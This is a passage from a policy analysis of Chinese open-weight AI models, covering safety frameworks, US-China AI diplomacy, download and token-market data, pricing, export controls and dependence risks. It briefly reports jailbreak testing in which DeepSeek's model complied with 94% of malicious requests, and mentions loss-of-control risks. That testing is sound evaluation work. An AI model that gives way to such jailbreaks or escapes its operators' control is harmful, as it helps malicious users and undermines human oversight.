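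### China's safety frameworks

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety company, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that society should not accept. The risks include cyberattacks, biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The approach resembles that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which also link stronger protection to more dangerous capabilities.

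The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models and found that none had crossed a red line. Most had reached the yellow zone for persuasion, and the testers couldn't rule this out for biology and chemistry. No model had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but models have become so much better at hacking since then that this result is weak evidence about K3.1 Pro. The framework is voluntary, and neither organisation can stop Moonshot from publishing a model.

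Chinese developers publish some safety tests and tools of their own. DeepSeek's 2025 Nature article on R1 rated the model's safety without a filter as moderate, roughly equal to that of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rating improved when DeepSeek added the filter it uses on its own service, but anyone who downloads R1 has to set up a filter themselves. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 compared how that model and other Chinese open models responded to harmful requests and common tricks for bypassing safeguards. Alibaba has released Qwen3Guard, a family of models that detect unsafe requests and answers. All three concern how a model responds, and none sets a level of capability at which the company would keep the weights private.

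Zhipu promised more at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, where it committed to define what level of risk is intolerable and not to deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. But in December 2025 the American evaluation organisation METR listed 12 companies that had published frameworks for doing this, and none was Chinese.

Independent tests have found that Chinese models have much weaker safeguards than American ones. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The 2026 tests of GLM-5.3 found a similar contrast with Claude. CAISI and Anthropic both have reasons to present Chinese models as unsafe, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

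Nationality is not the only factor, however. The Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, graded eight companies' safety practices in December 2025. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek each got a D and Alibaba got a D−, but the American companies Meta and xAI also got Ds. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, which was only a C+.

China's binding rules for generative AI cover open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues find that they focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on tests for new dangerous abilities. Xi Jinping did call for better measures against "loss of control" in his July speech. Webster notes that the phrase covers more in Chinese politics than an AI system escaping its operators, although it probably includes that.

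Some Chinese scholars want to restrict weights directly. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Huang Li to ban the publication of any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find system vulnerabilities. Read literally, the ban would have blocked the release of GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro. In its October draft, Beijing instead promised simple approval for most new open releases, so it has not accepted a rule as strict as Huang's.

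### The hotline and the "joint guardrails"

During a state visit that President Trump hosted in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and announced a regular dialogue on AI. Amodei welcomed the hotline in a footnote to his November essay.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

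None of these announcements, as reported, includes a commitment on published weights. Keeping military decisions under human control would not stop Moonshot from publishing its next model. The hotline could be more useful, because if Chinese testers found that an open model could help make a pathogen, they could warn Washington in time for American hosting companies to stop serving the model. The warning would help most if it came before publication.

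## Does sharing give followers leverage over the leaders?

A follower has leverage if it can change what a leader does by changing the consequences of the leader's choices. Chinese companies have gained some leverage by publishing their models. OpenAI released open weights in 2025 partly because of Chinese competition, and a US ban on Chinese models would now upset many American companies. But OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year despite the free competition, and trade diplomacy explains China's most valuable concessions from Washington better than the published models do.

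### What downloads measure

Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. The figures come from Hugging Face (2026), which also reports that about half of all downloads over four years were of models from individuals or groups without a clear home country. Any ranking of countries therefore depends on how one counts those models.

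Most downloads from Hugging Face are of small models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises the platform's own study of activity up to August, reports that models with fewer than a billion weights made up 83% of all downloads to date. No model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. Kimi K3 is thousands of times larger than a billion-weight model, so China's share of downloads is a poor guide to how many customers choose K3 over Claude Fable 5.

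Alibaba's Qwen is the most popular base for other developers' models. Luong counted more than 100,000 derivatives in March 2026, and Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* put the number above 200,000 in August. It cautions that downloads alone do not translate into products, revenue or use by businesses.

Alibaba earns nothing when somebody downloads Qwen, and download counts can overstate use because an automated test may download the same file every night. They can also understate it. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on American servers, and one of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day, according to Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*. Airbnb needs to download the weights only once to handle all of those conversations.

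Marketplace data measures use more directly. OpenRouter lets developers send requests to hundreds of models through one account and counts the tokens each model processes. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). They still held the top three places in October. Sinolytics, a consultancy that follows China, found that Chinese models processed more than four times as many tokens on OpenRouter as American ones.

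But OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market. a16z's *State of AI* reported in late 2025 that OpenRouter processed about 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API averaged 8.6 trillion. OpenRouter later grew to about 3 trillion, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, which puts Google's API at 14 trillion a day at the end of 2025. Developers who use a marketplace can switch models easily, so they probably care more about price than a bank with a long contract does. Sinolytics also attributes a jump of about 150% in weekly tokens to free offers from Tencent and Nvidia.

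Token counts also don't reflect large differences in price. Sinolytics lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.28 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.8 at $25, about 89 times as much. Suppose customers use four times as many Chinese tokens as American ones. At these two prices, they would spend only 4/89, or 4.5%, as much on Chinese models as on American ones. If Chinese tokens instead cost a third as much as American ones, customers would spend a third more on Chinese models than on American ones.

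An American developer can lose a sale without a Chinese developer earning anything. Airbnb and DoorDash, a food delivery company, told congressional investigators that they had not paid any Chinese model developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

### Prices, customers and revenue

Xinhua reported that at its launch, Kimi K3 cost a third as much as Claude Fable 5 through the API. That price difference gives customers a strong reason to switch if either model can do their work. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that for routine tasks, cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less than frontier ones.

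There is little evidence that such offers forced the leaders to cut prices. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models from $75 to $25 per million output tokens in November 2025, but OpenAI and Google were already selling strong models for less than Opus, so Chinese competition is only one possible reason. Opus 4.8 still cost $25 in 2026, after several more Chinese releases.

Leaders can keep prices high if customers do not switch to cheaper models. Tunguz (2025) found only a weak relationship between price and use on OpenRouter and concluded that closed developers retained pricing power for critical work. K3 appeared seven months later, and by then Axios was reporting that companies were moving routine work to cheaper Chinese models. An investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. Even then, OpenAI and Anthropic could earn most of the money from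 the remaining 5% if those requests were difficult and valuable enough.

Despite competition from free models, OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web. Fortune reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Free models may have contributed to the pause, but so may competition from Anthropic and Google. OpenAI might have earned more without Chinese competition. It had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so even a small loss of pricing power could make its investments harder to finance.

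Cursor, a coding tool made by the American company Anysphere, is a better example of how an open model can weaken a leader's bargaining position. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor also offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so having its own model reduces what Anysphere needs to buy from them. Nobody has shown that Anysphere got a lower price from either company as a result, but having an alternative should help it negotiate.

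### American companies publish models too

In August 2025 OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that month that competition from Chinese open models had been an important factor in the decision, though not the only one. This is unusually direct evidence that open releases changed a leader's behaviour, but the change was limited because OpenAI kept its best models closed.

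The US government's AI Action Plan had endorsed open models a month earlier. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* describes this as a shift in American policy away from closed models. DeepSeek-R1 had come out six months before the plan and probably helped the case for open models. But the plan also aimed to spread American technology abroad, which officials could have wanted even if no Chinese model had been released.

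More American models followed in 2026. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, published its first model the same week that Moonshot announced K3. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes Beam, a model that the American start-up Reflection AI released in October. Beam has 501 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active at a time. Nvidia, which has invested about $800 million in Reflection, would have a reason to support open models even without Chinese competition, because they increase demand for its chips.

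These releases have not yet closed the gap. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They concluded that the United States still had no open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wanted.

American open models also received lighter treatment from the government. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its plan for testing new models before release. Xinhua, citing American media, reported that the plan left out American open-weight models and covered only closed American ones with the most advanced cyber capabilities. Officials may have wanted to help American open models compete with Chinese ones. They may also have thought those models too weak to need testing yet, since an open model could face review later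 if its capabilities improved sharply.

If American developers publish good models, Chinese developers lose some of their advantage, because a customer who wants a model that nobody can switch off could choose an American one. Followers that want to weaken the leaders' hold on customers may welcome this, but a Chinese company that publishes models to find customers will not.

### Why export law hardly reaches published weights

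Even the rescinded 2025 rule on AI exports would not have stopped open releases, because it did not control open-weight models (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). American export rules generally exclude information that anyone can already obtain. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule therefore covered only a narrow class of models and left most open-source development uncontrolled.

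The exclusion also reflects a practical problem, since nobody can contain published weights, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes. Export controls fit Chinese models even less well, because an American company that downloads K3 is importing it. The Entity List doesn't help either, because it restricts only sales to listed companies, and Zhipu published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 while on it.

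Computing power is the most obvious chokepoint where export controls might still work, as Khawam argues they can. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule may delay Moonshot's next model, but K3.1 Pro is already public.

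Hosting companies are another chokepoint. By September, the debate in Washington included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Such a rule would affect most users of K3, who can't afford to run it themselves, but Airbnb could avoid it by moving a smaller Qwen model to its own servers.

The government has the most freedom over what it buys. The China FIREWALL Act, a bill introduced in the House on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models and software built on them. A section of the Senate's proposed defence budget law would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department and extend it to "derivative models", including those substantially distilled or fine-tuned from a restricted model. Neither was law when Zhou described them in mid-October. Enforcing the ban on derivatives would be hard, because a developer can rename a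 model and need not disclose where it came from. The public learned that Composer 2 was based on Kimi only after an outside developer identified the underlying model.

Any licensing system for publishing weights inside the United States could also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that a licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

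### The July 2026 letter

On 8 July 2026, *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) relayed a report that the US government was considering limits on companies' use of Chinese models. K3 appeared the following week. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation.

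Microsoft organised the industry's open letter, which warned against broad restrictions on open models. By September, Lawfare counted Nvidia, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations among its supporters. Some had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers to host them. Many smaller companies also benefit from cheap models, whatever country the models come from.

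Restricting American open models could also help China. Just Security argues that governments, universities and start-ups that can't afford to build their own frontier models will build on open ones, and will turn to Chinese models if American developers stop publishing theirs. This is a strong argument against restricting American releases, but it does not apply to restricting only Chinese models.

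Dean Ball of OpenAI argued that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because developers will invest less in frontier models if free competitors soon take away the profit. Scientific American quotes his warning that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as public infrastructure. Anthropic's Amodei asked for safety tests rather than a ban.

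Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that Ball misunderstood how markets create value. It called for a mix of open and closed models and an end to export controls that fail to achieve their aims. It also argued that companies that provide access to models are often better placed to deal with misuse.

If Ball is right, followers have considerable leverage, because each free model they release makes it harder for American companies to pay for the next frontier model. But a free model that stays behind the frontier does not necessarily reduce the leader's reward for improving its own. A leader that can attract investors may spend more to stay ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public when K3 appeared, and Axios noted that their valuations depended on frontier AI remaining scarce and lucrative. A failed share sale that investors blamed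 on free models would be strong evidence for Ball's argument.

### Open releases or trade diplomacy?

A US interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2025. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a June 2026 Reuters report, says the administration then held off to avoid friction with Beijing. DeepSeek's open models probably do not explain the delay, because the group also included the memory-chip maker CXMT, which would not have benefited from DeepSeek's popularity with American programmers.

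Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China also looks like a result of trade policy. Nvidia's wish to sell more chips and Beijing's bargaining power in trade explain it better than the popularity of Chinese models does. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) argues that the chips help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term. For a developer like Moonshot, the chips may matter more than any change that open releases have produced in Washington.

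In November 2026, the Trump administration was considering a rule that would make American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that officials wanted to discourage use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. American companies' reliance on the models and the government's relations with China therefore both gave officials reasons to avoid a ban. Even a US government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

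| American decision | Likely contribution of open releases | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, August 2025 | Substantial, by Altman's own account | A wish to win developers |
| The AI Action Plan endorses open models, July 2025 | Probably substantial | Promoting American technology abroad |
| The administration holds back the listing of DeepSeek and others | Small | Avoiding friction with Beijing |
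| Washington allows H200 sales to China | Small | Trade policy and Nvidia's sales |
| The White House leaves American open models out of testing, August 2026 | Possible | The models were less capable |
| Officials discuss disclosure instead of a ban, November 2026 | Substantial, because many companies use the models | Relations with Beijing and opposition to AI regulation |

A follower's success can also provoke a response that weakens it. Anthropic introduced new defences against distillation in October. According to Zhou, the company says these defences reduced the amount of reasoning that others could extract from its models by 90% to 99%. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November that the US government and American developers were together cutting off methods that Chinese companies had long relied on. If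 K3's popularity helped prompt these actions, Moonshot's open releases reduced its access to the computing power and data it needs for its next model.

Publishing a model also gives a country little bargaining power. Moonshot can't get Washington to drop its chip controls by threatening to take K3 away from American users, and the American economy already has whatever benefit K3 brings. Beijing can threaten only to withhold future models. Its October draft export controls make that threat more plausible, but carrying it out would push American companies towards the American alternatives that the House committees want to fund.

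### One dependence for another?

The House committees fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models, as small telephone companies once depended on Huawei. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace Huawei's and ZTE's equipment. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that models may be harder to remove than radios because developers adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

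DoorDash's experience suggests that replacing a model is usually easier than that. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one model, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Anysphere, whose main product uses Kimi, told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, though it had announced no decision or timetable. The plan suggests that even Anysphere thinks it could do without them.

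This dependence is milder than reliance on a closed model because old copies keep working. But a company that wants the next version has to accept its terms. The committees wrote that "the monetization phase has begun", referring to stricter licences such as Kimi K3's.

Poorer countries may find it harder to switch than DoorDash does, because they have fewer engineers. Malaysia announced in 2025 that its sovereign AI system would run on DeepSeek. The Indian government had backed the AI company Sarvam to build a national model, but Sarvam drew criticism in November 2026 for reselling DeepSeek. Indian customers may get a better model this way, but the country gains little experience in building its own.

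Countries that use open weights still depend on American hardware. The Commerce Department's November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies, because the chips might end up in China. Malaysia can keep its copies of DeepSeek's models, but it now needs Washington's permission for many of the chips that could run them. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open weights are a more capable fallback than people commonly assume, but also a more politically exposed one.

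A country can reduce this exposure by keeping copies of models from several developers and testing in advance whether its systems work with each. It would still need chips, but neither the United States nor China could disable its AI services by withdrawing a model.
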